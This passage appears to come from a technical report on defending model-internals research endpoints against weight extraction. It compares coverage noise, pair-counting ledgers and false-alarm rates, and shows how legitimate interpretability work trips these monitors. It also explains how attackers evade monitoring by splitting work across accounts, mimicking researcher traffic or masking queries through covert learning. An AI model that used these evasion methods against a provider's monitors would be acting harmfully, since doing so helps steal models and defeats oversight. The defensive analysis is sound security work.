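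Some attacks require the attacker to control the distance between queries. In a finite-difference attack, the estimate is wrong if the step is so large that the function bends between the two points, or so small that rounding error hides the change in output. The usable steps therefore lie in a limited range, which a monitor can look for.

The curvature attack of Hasan and Vassilev could produce a strong signal. Apart from the centre, every probe in its grid lies exactly one step from an earlier probe. If the step is 0.01 and the attacker sends the grid in order, every nearest distance is 0.01. The statistic *W* is undefined when all the distances are equal, because its denominator is zero, so the monitor would need a separate rule that raises an alarm in that case. Rotating the grid so that each probe changes all 4,096 numbers instead of one or two would not hide the pattern from this test,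 because rotation leaves distances unchanged.

The binary search that Milli and colleagues used to find where hidden units switch leaves a different pattern. Each new probe falls halfway between two earlier ones, so the distance to the nearest earlier probe halves at each step, from 0.5 to 0.25, 0.125 and so on. For ten steps *W* is 0.69, far below the thresholds of 0.87 to 0.96 that PRADA used on images.

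PRADA would still need changes. It compares images that have the same predicted class. Activation and gradient queries have no obvious equivalent of a class, so the monitor could instead compare vectors that a user sends to the same layer. PRADA also assumes that distances between an honest user's queries follow a normal distribution, which nobody has checked for interventions and which may not hold for real text prompts.

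The provider can filter out much honest traffic before measuring any distances. It can find a patched-in activation in the log if the endpoint returned it earlier, or recompute it if the user names the prompt it came from. Only vectors that the provider can't trace in either way would then need the distance test.

Steering vectors would still cause false alarms, because a researcher who tries one at ten evenly spaced strengths also produces equal distances. Counting directions helps distinguish these queries, which lie on one line, from the curvature grid, which has equal spacing in thousands of directions. A binary search also lies on one line, but its spacing shrinks. A researcher who uses bisection to find the weakest steering that works would look exactly like an attacker starting such a search, but the attacker has to repeat it for every hidden unit.

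Some audits would be harder to distinguish from extraction. Casper and colleagues list latent-space attacks, in which an auditor alters a model's activations to make it fail, among the techniques that need access to internals. An auditor searching by trial and error for the smallest change that causes a failure may have a legitimate reason to take many tiny steps.

### The vectors the endpoint returns

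Embedding services are the commercial products most similar to activation endpoints. They run an encoder, a model that turns an input into a vector, and customers train small models on the vectors for their own tasks. Dziedzic, Dhawan and colleagues (2022) observed in *On the Difficulty of Defending Self-Supervised Learning against Model Extraction* that these vectors have far more dimensions than a classifier's scores. They found that training a copy directly on stolen vectors took few queries, and that defences for classifiers did not transfer easily. According to *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models* (2022), an attacker could steal an ImageNet encoder with under a fifth of the queries needed to train it.

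Abnormal use is also hard to define for a service with many purposes. *StolenEncoder* (2022) argues that an encoder is supposed to accept queries from many tasks, so no single distribution represents normal traffic. The same is true of a research endpoint.

Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023), in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*, avoided this problem by measuring how widely each user's returned vectors spread. They assumed that an honest customer works on one task, whose vectors cluster in a small part of the space, while someone copying the encoder needs vectors from all over the space. A user's coverage is the part of the space that their returned vectors have reached so far.

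B4B estimates coverage with locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar vectors tend to share one. It uses random projections and 4,096 buckets. In the standard version of this method, the provider draws 12 random directions and takes the dot product of each returned vector with each direction. Each dot product gives one bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not, and the 12 bits identify one of 2<sup>12</sup> = 4,096 buckets. Coverage is the share of buckets that contain at least one of the user's vectors.

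The invented example below uses vectors of three numbers and three directions, (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1), which divide the vectors into eight buckets.

| User | Returned vector | Products with the three directions | Bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel-review project | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 111 |
| Hotel-review project | (0.8, 0.4, 0.1) | 1.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 111 |
| Hotel-review project | (0.7, 0.1, 0.3) | 0.8, −0.2, 0.9 | 101 |
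| Hotel-review project | (0.9, 0.3, 0.2) | 1.2, 0.1, 0.8 | 111 |
| Copier | (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 1.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 111 |
| Copier | (−0.8, 0.1, 0.4) | −0.7, −0.3, −0.5 | 000 |
| Copier | (0.2, 0.9, −0.3) | 1.1, 1.2, −1.0 | 110 |
| Copier | (−0.5, 0.3, −0.6) | −0.2, 0.9, −1.4 | 010 |

After four queries each, the project has filled two of eight buckets (25%) and the copier four (50%).

B4B does not raise an alarm. It adds random noise to the vectors it returns, and the noise grows with coverage. If *E* is the share of buckets filled, the standard deviation of the noise is

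σ = λ × (exp(ln(α/λ) × *E*/β) − 1)

where Dubiński and colleagues set λ to 10<sup>−6</sup>, α to 1 and β to 0.8. The noise then reaches 1 when 80% of buckets are full. At 25% coverage, σ is about 0.00007, and at 50% it is 0.006, both negligible. At about 76% it reaches 0.5, which was enough to reduce the classifiers in their tests to random guessing.

In the experiments, 50,000 images from any of the simple datasets representing honest use filled under 30% of the buckets. An attacker who sent varied ImageNet images filled 80% after about 100,000 queries. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder or on a stolen copy of it.

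| User | Queries | Without B4B | With B4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Whole CIFAR-10 dataset | 90.4% | 90.2% |
| Attacker with ImageNet photographs | 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.7% |
| Attacker with ImageNet photographs | 100,000 | 68.1% | 12.0% |
| Attacker with web pictures (LAION-5B) | 100,000 | 64.9% | 41.0% |
| Attacker with two accounts | 50,000 each | Not tested | 39.6% |
| Attacker with six accounts | 16,700 each | Not tested | 26.6% |

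With B4B in place, the single-account attacker did worse after more queries, because the later vectors were so noisy. B4B also transforms each account's vectors differently, for example by shuffling their entries, so attackers with several accounts had to send some of the same pictures from two accounts to work out how the vectors corresponded.

These results depend on honest users' queries filling only a small share of the buckets. When Dubiński and colleagues lowered β to 30% of buckets, the honest CIFAR-10 user's accuracy fell from 90.4% to 88.1%. The number of buckets also needs tuning. About 50,000 ImageNet queries filled nearly all of 256 buckets, but with 16,384 buckets, ImageNet queries never filled more than 40%. The tests covered only image encoders.

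*ADAGE* (Xu, Boenisch and Dziedzic, 2025) extended the idea to graph neural networks, which make predictions about items in a network, such as papers linked by shared authors. It replaces the random buckets with communities, which are groups of closely linked items in the training data. It assigns each query to the nearest community according to the model's internal representation, and adds noise or wrong labels as the user's queries reach a larger share of the communities. On a network of 3,025 papers, a copy trained on the returned vectors reached 87.3% accuracy without the defence and 32.0% with it. Honest users who stayed within one community generally lost less than three percentage points of accuracy.

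An attacker who knew the communities and sent queries mostly from one of them reached 55.2%. A narrow set of queries still produced a partial copy, and the same could happen at research endpoints. Xu and colleagues also concede that honest users with diverse queries receive more noise.

Noise may offer limited protection. *BESA* (Ren, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers who trained networks to undo the noise or rounding on an encoder's vectors raised the accuracy of their stolen copies by up to 24.6 percentage points. The tests did not include B4B.

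### Why coverage does not carry over

A provider could compute coverage for each layer of a language model. It would probably need to subtract the layer's average activation first, because activations tend to share a large common component that would put most of them in a few buckets. Coverage might then reveal someone who collects activations on every subject to copy the model's general behaviour.

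Honest research can involve queries as broad as those used for extraction. Training a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features, requires activations from text on nearly every subject. These would fill most of the buckets for the layer being studied, so B4B would treat the project as extraction.

Someone copying one matrix may fill very few buckets. Suppose a matrix row has the weights (3, 4), and the attacker receives the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) with their outputs, 3.00 and 3.04. The first output gives the first weight, 3. Dividing the difference between the outputs, 0.04, by 0.01 gives the second weight, 4. The two inputs point in almost the same direction, so they would nearly always share a bucket, but they are enough to recover the whole row. If the endpoint rounded outputs to one decimal place, both would be 3.0 and the attacker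 would calculate the second weight as 0.

Coverage measures large differences between vectors, but someone can solve for weights using vectors that differ only enough for the differences to survive rounding. In principle, 4,096 vectors from five prompts about gardening could determine a matrix while filling a small share of the buckets.

Coverage is an even worse measure of extraction for gradients. The gradient of one logit with respect to the final activation is that logit's row of the unembedding matrix, so it is the same for every prompt. A user's first request would reveal the whole row, and a thousand requests would still fill only one bucket. Requesting all 32,000 rows would fill more buckets, but the coverage figure would not show that the vectors were weights.

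### Counting what each account has received

Methods that compare a user with honest traffic need a baseline of normal use. A monitor can instead keep a running count of what each account could already work out about the model, as the decision-tree monitor of Kesarwani and colleagues does. For language-model internals, the provider could count the independent input-output pairs each account has received for each matrix.

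The ledger below is an invented example for a model of width 4,096. All activations and gradients are at 16-bit precision. Accounts B and C read the same 4,096-by-4,096 matrix using different prompts.

| Account | What it received | Bytes | Progress towards a matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outputs of all 32 layers, 96 positions, 43 prompts | 1.1 GB | None by simple algebra |
| B | Input and output of one matrix, two prompts of 1,024 tokens | 34 MB | 2,047 of 4,096 pairs |
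| C | The same, for two other prompts | 34 MB | 2,047 of 4,096 pairs |
| B and C together | | 67 MB | 4,093 of 4,096 pairs |
| D | Gradients of 8,000 logits at the input of the final matrix | 66 MB | 8,000 of 32,000 rows |

A limit on bytes would flag only account A, which has made no progress by this measure because no single matrix connects one layer's output to the next. Accounts B and C each have half the minimum number of pairs, but together they are still three pairs short of it because all four prompts open with the same token.

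The ledger has to match a matrix's inputs with its outputs by prompt, not by request. Otherwise, an account could request the inputs on Monday and the outputs for the same text on Friday without breaking a rule that checks each request separately. Two accounts could also split the task, with one requesting the inputs and the other the outputs.

Counting vectors overstates a user's progress when many of them are similar, so the provider should count independent directions. For each matrix, it can keep a running sum of *xx*<sup>T</sup>, the table of products of every pair of entries in an input vector *x*. The eigenvalues of this sum play the same role as the singular values in the attack by Carlini and colleagues. The number of eigenvalues clearly above rounding error is the number of directions the user could solve for. At width 4,096 and 64-bit precision, the table takes 134 megabytes, so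 one for each of 32 layers would take about 4.3 gigabytes per account.

The provider can add the tables of two accounts, so it can check any suspected group without storing its prompts again. This works if each table contains only inputs whose outputs the same account received. If one account holds the inputs and another holds the outputs, the provider has to match them using the log.

The provider must also choose a threshold below which it treats variation as rounding error. At 16-bit precision, directions in which the vectors vary less than a thousandth as much as in the strongest one give a user little information at first. But averaging over many prompts makes these directions usable, so the provider should lower the threshold as query volume grows to avoid underestimating what the user has learned.

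Counting bits has a precedent in computer security. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls a provider's server and hides weights inside ordinary replies. Their check replays each reply with the same random seed and measures how far its tokens differ from those the model should have chosen, which limits how much hidden data the replies can carry. With this check, under 0.5% of the traffic from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model could carry hidden data. They estimate that stealing a 1-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one day.

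That check would not stop extraction through an internal-access endpoint, since Rinberg and colleagues exclude cases where the system reveals its weights as intended behaviour. Their argument about time also applies here, because nobody may want the model any more if extracting it takes years. If a provider allowed 400 independent pairs per matrix per month, an account would need more than ten months to reach 4,096. The provider would have to continue the same count when it lightly updates a model, even under a new product name, because the updated model shares most of its weights with the previous one.

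A running count needs no reference traffic and starts with an account's first request, so it would work on a dishonest researcher with no honest history. However, it doesn't measure intent, so an honest project that needs both sides of a matrix would reach the limit as fast as a thief. It also misses a stolen key unless the thief receives enough data to reach the limit, so the provider would still need to compare each account's activity with its own past.

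The more serious weakness is that the ledger covers only attacks whose arithmetic the provider understands. Account A could train a copy of a layer on its 4,128 pairs of successive outputs, and no published result gives the number of pairs needed for a good copy. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that current theory cannot quantify the limits of extraction under different constraints. A provider could measure the number of pairs needed for its own model by having staff train copies of a layer on growing numbers of pairs and test how well each copy works in place of the original.

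## Which legitimate interpretability work sets off an alarm?

Much ordinary interpretability research would set off the detectors described so far. Some methods use prompts that no customer would write, and others collect enough data to rebuild parts of the model, whether or not the researcher wants to. Most of the alarms below are predictions based on comparing published research protocols with how the detectors work, not test results. The exception is honest benchmark runs, which Khilar tested by simulating them in chat traffic.

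### Prompts that look strange

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier in a text and A appears again, the head attends to the earlier B and makes B more likely to come next. To find induction heads, researchers give a model the same string of random tokens twice in a row. The model can't use meaning to predict random tokens, so a head that keeps attending to the token after the current token's earlier copy is probably following the repetition.

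A test for induction heads can use very few tokens. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) repeated 50 random tokens four times and averaged over five such sequences, or 1,000 tokens in total. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) used 30 sequences to check whether ten heads that respond to a suggested answer were merely induction heads. Seven of the model's 1,024 heads qualified, but none of the ten did. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) used far more data, scoring heads on 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, or 1.28 million tokens.

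An interpretability study that sends a model 10,000 random sequences would fill six of the 1,500-prompt windows that Liu and colleagues used, and their test would almost certainly flag all six. A study that sends five sequences would not fill one window. These queries do resemble theft, because Carlini and colleagues used random prompts to recover a model's final matrix.

The data returned distinguish the induction test from the attack on the final matrix better than the prompts do, because the test needs attention weights and the attack needs logits. But attention weights take up a lot of space. One sequence of 200 tokens in a model with 1,024 heads produces about 41 million of them, or 82 megabytes at 16-bit precision, although the researcher wants only one score per head. *Tracing mechanisms* also measures whether each head copies the token it attends to, which involves multiplying the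 head's output by the final matrix. A researcher without the model's weights would have to ask the provider to do that multiplication or obtain the matrix.

Safety researchers also search for nonsense strings that make a model misbehave or strongly activate one of its units. A common approach is to estimate how replacing each token would affect the target behavior or activation, test the most promising swaps, keep the best one and repeat. A search that tests 256 swaps in each of 500 rounds would add 128,000 runs to the log, many with prompts that differ by a single token.

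A search that uses gradients to choose token swaps in a prompt would trip a rule against near-identical prompts and any test for odd text. It can also leak weights. In each round, the researcher gets a list of 32,000 scores, one per vocabulary token, for each of the 20 positions. Each list is the embedding matrix multiplied by a gradient of length 4,096, so it has the same structure as the logits that Carlini and colleagues collected. After 500 rounds the researcher has 10,000 lists. If these vary enough, the same algebra gives the whole embedding matrix, up to an unknown 4,096 × 4,096 factor. The provider can prevent this by choosing the swaps on its own servers and returning only the resulting prompts.

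### Thousands of runs on the same prompt

Activation patching starts from a pair of prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different answers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with the same sentence about "ada". The researchers save the activations from the first, clean prompt. They then run the second, corrupted prompt again and again, each time replacing one activation with its clean counterpart, and measure how much of the clean behaviour returns:

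restored share = (patched score − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the clean prompt scores 3, the corrupted prompt −1 and the patched run 2, the patch has restored 75% of the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the term "denoising" for patching clean activations into a corrupted run, which finds activations sufficient for a behaviour. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run, called noising, finds the activations necessary for it.

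The letter-counting study patched every layer at every token position. For a 32-layer model and a ten-token prompt, that is 320 patched runs per pair, so 100 pairs take 32,000 requests. Li and colleagues' attack on Pythia-70m required almost exactly as many requests, and it also sent the same prompt repeatedly. The researchers in the letter-counting study kept only pairs whose clean and corrupted scores differed by more than 0.5, so the log would also contain runs on the pairs they dropped.

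A provider could distinguish patching from extraction by tracing the supplied vectors, since in patching each one comes from a run on another prompt. Patching researchers also need very little output. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score text, reruns the model once for each attention and feed-forward block and records one number per run. If the endpoint instead returned every logit from 32,000 runs, an honest patching study could easily collect the 4,100 or so independent logit vectors that reveal the final matrix.

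Gradient attribution replaces most of these runs with an estimate. *AtP* (2024) takes the dot product of the change in each activation between the two prompts and the gradient of the result with respect to that activation. If an activation changes by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (2, 1), the estimated effect of patching it is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component, whereas exact patching in a model with 1,024 heads would take 1,024 runs per prompt.

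The estimates assume that the model responds linearly, so they can be badly wrong. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in its GPT-2 test, and corrects the estimates with a few exact runs. A careful researcher might therefore send almost nothing but gradient requests for a week, then a burst of interventions. A monitor that compares each account with its own past could wrongly flag this change as a sign of a stolen key.

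Gradient requests are few but large. With 64 blocks, ten positions and a width of 4,096, the two sets of activations and one set of gradients take up about 16 megabytes per prompt pair at 16-bit precision. A thousand pairs take up about 16 gigabytes, more than the 14 gigabytes of weights in a 7-billion-parameter model. Gradients can also expose weights directly. Researchers often measure the difference between the logits of two answers, and the gradient of that difference at the input of the final matrix is exactly the difference between two rows of the matrix. Researchers need only one estimate per component and position, or 640 numbers per pair, rather than the vectors themselves.

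Steering studies generate a lot of text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making a model bring up a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. It used 500 concepts, ten instructions per concept and 14 steering strengths, which took 70,000 replies of up to 128 tokens for each method and layer. Testing four layers across two models took 280,000 replies per method. DeepSeek's distillation campaign against Claude used just over 150,000 exchanges, so a limit on reply volume low enough to catch it would also stop this study.

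Steering toward 500 concepts uses 500 directions, over a fifth of the 2,304 dimensions in the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, so counting directions helps less than it does for a single steering vector. Step size is a better clue, because a steering vector has to be large enough to change what the model writes, whereas an attacker measuring curvature needs tiny steps and must also combine directions in pairs. Steered text that keeps returning to one subject, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, would also be poor training data for a general copy of the model.

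### Harvesting activations

Training a sparse autoencoder takes far more data than any other method here. For *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 of them on Google's Gemma 2 models, each on 4 to 16 billion tokens. For the 9-billion-parameter model, activations from 8 billion tokens at one place in one layer take up about 110 terabytes. The project saved about 22 petabytes. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor project for the Gemma 3 models stored about 110 petabytes and trained over 1 trillion parameters.

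Academic projects use less data, but it still takes up far more space than the weights of the model they study. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained on activations from one layer of Gemma-2-2B for about 50 million tokens and used 500 million tokens to calculate summary statistics. At 16-bit precision, 500 million activation vectors of width 2,304 fill 2.3 terabytes, more than 400 times the size of the model's weights.

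Researchers also have a financial reason to store activations, though an intruder could copy them. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

Gemma Scope collected activations at three places in each layer: the outputs of the attention heads before a matrix combines them, the output of the feed-forward block, and the running total that the layer passes on. The running total equals the previous layer's total plus the contributions of the attention and feed-forward blocks, so a user can subtract the other two terms to get the attention contribution. The user then has both the input and the output of the matrix that combines the heads, apart from a normalisation step in Gemma 2 that rescales the output. A few thousand tokens would in principle be enough to solve for that matrix in every layer.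 Google owns the models and had no use for this, but an outside project that requested the same activations from a closed model would receive the same information. A ledger that lists only requests for a matrix's immediate input and output would miss it, so the provider also has to check sums and differences of the requested activations.

The successor project's technical paper (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes transcoders, which are networks trained to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Researchers build them to explain what the block does, but a transcoder is also an approximate substitute for the block, and someone trying to copy the block would collect the same input-output pairs. For the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, the team also trained versions that cover every layer together. Nothing in the log could distinguish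 this work from theft, because the two differ only in what the user does with the result.

The prompts for these projects would often look harmless. Both Gemma projects mainly used text from the same distribution as the models' training data. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, the team took prompts from public collections of real conversations and had the models answer them. Khilar's monitor caught almost none of the simulated campaigns that used random prompts from real users, so it would probably miss these projects. Byte counts, coverage or the ledger would set off the alarm instead.

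### Benchmark runs

Outside evaluators often run a model through a fixed set of test questions. Khilar simulated honest groups that used 3 or 10 accounts to work through GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems. The two-scale test, which looks for accounts that share unusual subjects, raised an alarm in 79% to 80% of the weeks used to develop the monitor, as often as it did for distillation.

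Runs on MMLU, whose exam questions cover many subjects, set off the same test in only 2% to 7% of weeks, so the alarm seems to depend more on how narrow the queries are than on whether they come from a benchmark. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities are narrow by design, and a team testing a model only on virology would look more like the GSM8K groups than the MMLU ones.

The alarms persisted on later data. In the 17 weeks that Khilar kept aside for a final test, the two-scale test flagged 88% of runs by three accounts and 87% of runs by ten. Hollowed selection, the variant that ignores how specialised each account is on its own, flagged every ten-account run but only 34% of the three-account runs. A provider might reduce false alarms from small teams by using hollowed selection, but a larger consortium would still trigger it.

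The wording of queries does not help identify distillation either. The two-scale test caught coordinated campaigns of human-written GSM8K questions 94% of the time and machine-generated ones 79% of the time, although Khilar had expected machine-generated questions to reveal distillation. All of these results come from consumer chat logs.

The table puts the methods side by side. The volumes for patching and nonsense prompts come from the worked examples above.

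| Method | Inputs | Volume | Signal tripped | What would tell it apart from extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction-head test | Repeated random tokens | 1,000 to 1.28 million tokens | Odd text, distance from reference traffic | Exact repetition within each prompt, and only attention scores returned |
| Nonsense-prompt search | Strings changed one token at a time | 128,000 runs | Odd text, near-identical prompts, gradient rules | Each round builds on the last, and the endpoint returns no full score lists |
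| Activation patching | Pairs that differ in one detail | 320 runs per pair | Near-identical prompts, request volume | Supplied vectors come from earlier runs, and the user gets one or two logits |
| Gradient attribution | The same pairs | 3 passes and 16 megabytes per pair | Byte totals, gradient rules | The provider multiplies the vectors itself and returns one number per component |
| Steering sweep | Public instructions and added vectors | 70,000 replies per method and layer | Reply volume, equal spacing between vectors | Large steps along single directions |
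| Sparse autoencoder | Ordinary documents | 50 million to 16 billion tokens | Byte totals, coverage, sometimes the ledger | One quantity per layer, with no second side of a matrix |
| Transcoder | Ordinary documents | Gemma Scope 2 gives no token total | The same, and the ledger if it covers whole blocks | Nothing in the log |
| Benchmark run | Published test questions | One test set from a few accounts | Shared unusual topic | The questions match a known dataset |

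### How many alarms would be real?

Suppose 300 accounts have internal access and one belongs to an attacker. Each week, the detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts and has a 90% chance of flagging the attacker. It then flags about 3 honest accounts a week on average, and about 23% of its flags are correct (0.9 / (2.99 + 0.9)).

That assumes an attacker who extracts every week, but someone who needs a single matrix may finish in an afternoon. If the attacker is active in only one week of the year, the programme has 15,599 honest account-weeks and one bad one. Over the year, the detector raises about 156 false flags and has a 90% chance of flagging the attack, so about 1 flag in 174 is correct.

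| Honest accounts flagged per week | Correct flags if the attacker is active every week | False flags per year | Correct flags if the attacker is active for one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | 312 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 23% | 156 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 75% | 16 | 5% |

The first row may be the realistic one, since Khilar advises providers to expect about twice the false positive rate they aim for.

Even if a provider can manage three reviews a week, the flags would not fall on accounts at random. An autoencoder project downloads terabytes every week, so it would exceed a byte limit every week. An average flag rate of 1% could mean that the provider constantly reviews the same three honest projects and never contacts the other 296. Waiting for repeated flags before acting would not help, because the provider would single out these projects and miss an attacker who is active only once.

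### Why researchers make poor reference traffic

For half of the flags to be correct in the one-week case, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 17,000 account-weeks. It could not set that threshold from its own records. When a detector compares a new score with *n* honest ones, the strongest evidence it can find is that the new score exceeds them all, which happens by chance under honest use with probability 1/(*n* + 1). A 1% threshold therefore needs at least 99 honest scores, and a threshold of 1 in 17,000 needs about 17,000, which is more account-weeks than 300 accounts produce in a year.

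Checking the threshold takes even more data. By the reasoning Khilar applied to 24 quiet weeks, a provider needs 299 independent tests of honest accounts with no false alarms to be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate is under 1%. In the example, every honest account would have to pass.

Weeks from the same account resemble each other, so a year of logs from 300 accounts provides closer to 300 independent observations than to 15,600, the number of account-weeks. Liu and colleagues drew 1,000 honest calibration samples from their reference pool, which is easy with large public text datasets. Resampling the logs of a few dozen projects would also give 1,000 samples, but would add little new information.

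A volume threshold is even harder to set when projects need very different amounts of data. Suppose 297 accounts each receive about a gigabyte a week and three autoencoder projects receive 2 terabytes each. Those three make up the top 1%, so a threshold that flags only the top 1% lies near 2 terabytes. A thief could take 14 gigabytes, the size of a 7-billion-parameter model, and stay far below it. If the provider excluded the three projects when setting the threshold, it would flag them every week.

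A popular new paper or a conference deadline could also lead 20 research groups to run the same test on the same layers in one week, much as homework deadlines lead many chatbot users to ask similar questions at once. In a population of 300 accounts, 20 is nearly 7%, and there may be no similar week in the past logs.

### Separate references, declared workloads and approved plans

One remedy is to compare each project only with others that use the same method. A steering sweep would no longer look unusual next to patching studies, and a patching account that suddenly received terabytes would stand out. Mei and colleagues' image detector similarly benefited from judging each class separately.

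Grouping accounts by method makes each reference sample smaller. Dividing 300 accounts equally among six methods leaves 50 in each group, so the lowest false positive rate that each group can support is 1/51, or about 2%. A single attacker would also make up 2% of a group. In tests by Liu and colleagues, 1% contamination roughly halved detection of the most diluted attacks.

Provider staff could enlarge the references by running published protocols themselves. This should work well for induction tests, which have a nearly fixed form, and less well for open-ended projects. Staff would probably produce tidier logs than real researchers, who make mistakes, rerun failed jobs and abandon ideas, so the measured false positive rate would be too low.

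The provider can rule out some alarms without statistics if researchers declare each job's method, prompts, layers and expected volume before running it. For an induction test, the researcher can submit the random seed, and the provider can then regenerate every sequence and check that the log contains exactly those. For a benchmark run, the provider can match each prompt against the published questions. If declarations explained two of the three false flags in a typical week, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 23% to 47%. For a one-week attacker, it would rise only from 0.6% to about 1.7%.

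A declaration that matches the logs shows only that the user sent the queries they said they would send. They could still train a copy of the model on its answers to a benchmark, or use random tokens to recover its final weight matrix. A provider should therefore exempt a declared job from tests on its prompts, but still count what the endpoint returns.

The approved plan covers a whole project rather than a single job, so it can limit the returned data. For a patching study, the plan might allow vectors from the user's earlier runs and two logits per run. A request for a feed-forward block's hidden activations together with its output would fall outside the plan. Because this check needs no reference traffic from other accounts and works from the first request, it is the most promising of the three remedies for a population this small. No published study has measured how many false alarms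 it would raise.

Honest researchers often depart from their plans. A gradient study may need unplanned patching runs when its estimates prove wrong, and a patching study may have to test several times as many prompt pairs as it keeps. If the plan is too tight, the provider will flag ordinary progress, but a plan loose enough to cover every change would also allow much of what a thief needs.

The provider can settle some cases before any query arrives by reading the project's plan closely. It can work out which matrices the planned requests would expose, either directly or through sums and differences of the returned values, and offer a narrower set. A patching project could accept two logits instead of 32,000 without harming the research. A transcoder project needs both the input and the output of the block, so the researcher would leave with an approximate copy of that block even if the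 log matched the plan exactly. The provider has to decide whether to accept that when it reviews the plan.

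## Can an attacker who queries like a researcher be caught?

No test of the queries can distinguish an attacker from an honest researcher if both send requests with the same distribution. Most imitation is imperfect, though, and in tests on image classifiers and chat traffic, attackers who imitated honest users needed many extra queries or ended up with a worse copy of the model. This disadvantage could almost disappear at an endpoint that gives access to model internals, where some attacks work with a few prompts of ordinary text.

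### When the queries match

Khilar proves an upper limit on the detection rate for an attacker who queries like a researcher. Suppose honest accounts that behave exactly like the attacker's appear in a share π of weeks, and the detector raises an alarm in at most a share α of honest weeks. The detection rate is then at most α/π, whatever method the detector uses.

A week with the attack looks just like an honest week in which a matching group is active, so the detector has to raise alarms at the same rate in both. Suppose 50 of 1,000 honest weeks contain a matching group, and the detector is allowed 10 false alarms. Even if all 10 fall in those 50 weeks, it flags only 20% of them, so it catches at most 20% of attacks. The limit would be 2% if matching groups were active in half of all weeks, and 100% if they were active in only 1%.

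Suppose 15 of a provider's 300 research accounts train transcoders, which need both the input and the output of a feed-forward block, and the provider can tolerate three false flags a week. An attacker who makes the same requests as those 15 projects has at most a 20% chance of being flagged in any week. A flag would also be no evidence of an attack, because each of the 15 honest projects would be just as likely to get one.

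The proof assumes that the attacker matches honest researchers in everything the monitor can observe, including how an account's queries relate to one another and to those of other accounts. An attacker who sends the prompts a researcher would send but reads layers a researcher wouldn't read doesn't match. The proof also assumes that the attacker's activity is independent of whatever else happens that week. Khilar takes the argument from steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one, and concludes that a lasting defence needs some feature that differs between attackers and honest users.

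A similar trade-off appears when detecting attackers who send an image classifier many slightly different pictures to find one that fools it. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. derive upper limits on how many of these attackers a monitor can detect from query history at a given false positive rate.

If the attacker's queries differ even slightly from honest ones, the provider can accumulate evidence over time. Khilar shows that the best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks on average, where *D* measures how much evidence one week supplies. For α = 1%, ln(1/α) is 4.6, so the test takes about nine weeks if *D* is 0.5 and 46 weeks if better imitation cuts *D* to 0.1. This helps against a distillation campaign that runs for months, but not against an attacker who needs only an afternoon.

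Khilar also calculated how much a patient attacker could hide. In the chat logs, 1.48% of honest users' prompts were about the kind of mathematics that the simulated attacker wanted. An attacker who sends 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks could ask about 291 such questions and still match that share. The attacker could ask only about 51 more before an ideal monitor that already knew which accounts to watch could be expected to notice. The number of extra questions an attacker can hide grows with the square root of the total number of prompts, so sending four times as many prompts hides only twice as many extra questions.

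### Queries that only look alike

An attacker may not need to match a researcher's queries exactly if no feasible computation can find the difference. Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, designed algorithms that learn a function by querying it while an observer sees every query and answer. The algorithm must end with a good approximation of the function, and the observer must learn nothing beyond what some random examples of the function would have shown. Formally, an efficient program with access only to random examples must be able to produce fake logs that no efficient observer can distinguish from the real ones.

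Such an attacker can be caught only if the function is hard to learn from random examples and easy to learn from chosen queries. The standard case is a noisy parity function, which takes a string of bits, checks whether the number of 1s in certain secret positions is odd, and occasionally gives the wrong answer. Someone who can choose the queries flips one bit at a time and sees whether the answer tends to change. Ozer and Yun (2026) describe such an attack in *Lecture 19*, their notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning. The number of queries it needs grows only slightly faster than the number of bits *n*. The best known algorithm for learning from random examples takes roughly 2<sup>*n*/log *n*</sup> time, and the Learning Parity with Noise (LPN) assumption is that no efficient one exists.

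Canetti and Karchmer hide each useful query by adding a mask to it. Suppose the function has three input bits and its answer is 1 when exactly one of the first and third bits is 1. The attacker wants the answer for 100, which shows whether the first bit matters, but doesn't want to send 100. The attacker already has two random examples, 010 with the answer 0 and 001 with the answer 1. Adding them bit by bit (with 1 + 1 = 0) gives the mask 011, whose answer must be 0 + 1 = 1. The attacker adds the mask to 100, sends the result, 111, and gets the answer 0. Adding the mask's answer to this gives the answer for 100, which is 0 + 1 = 1.

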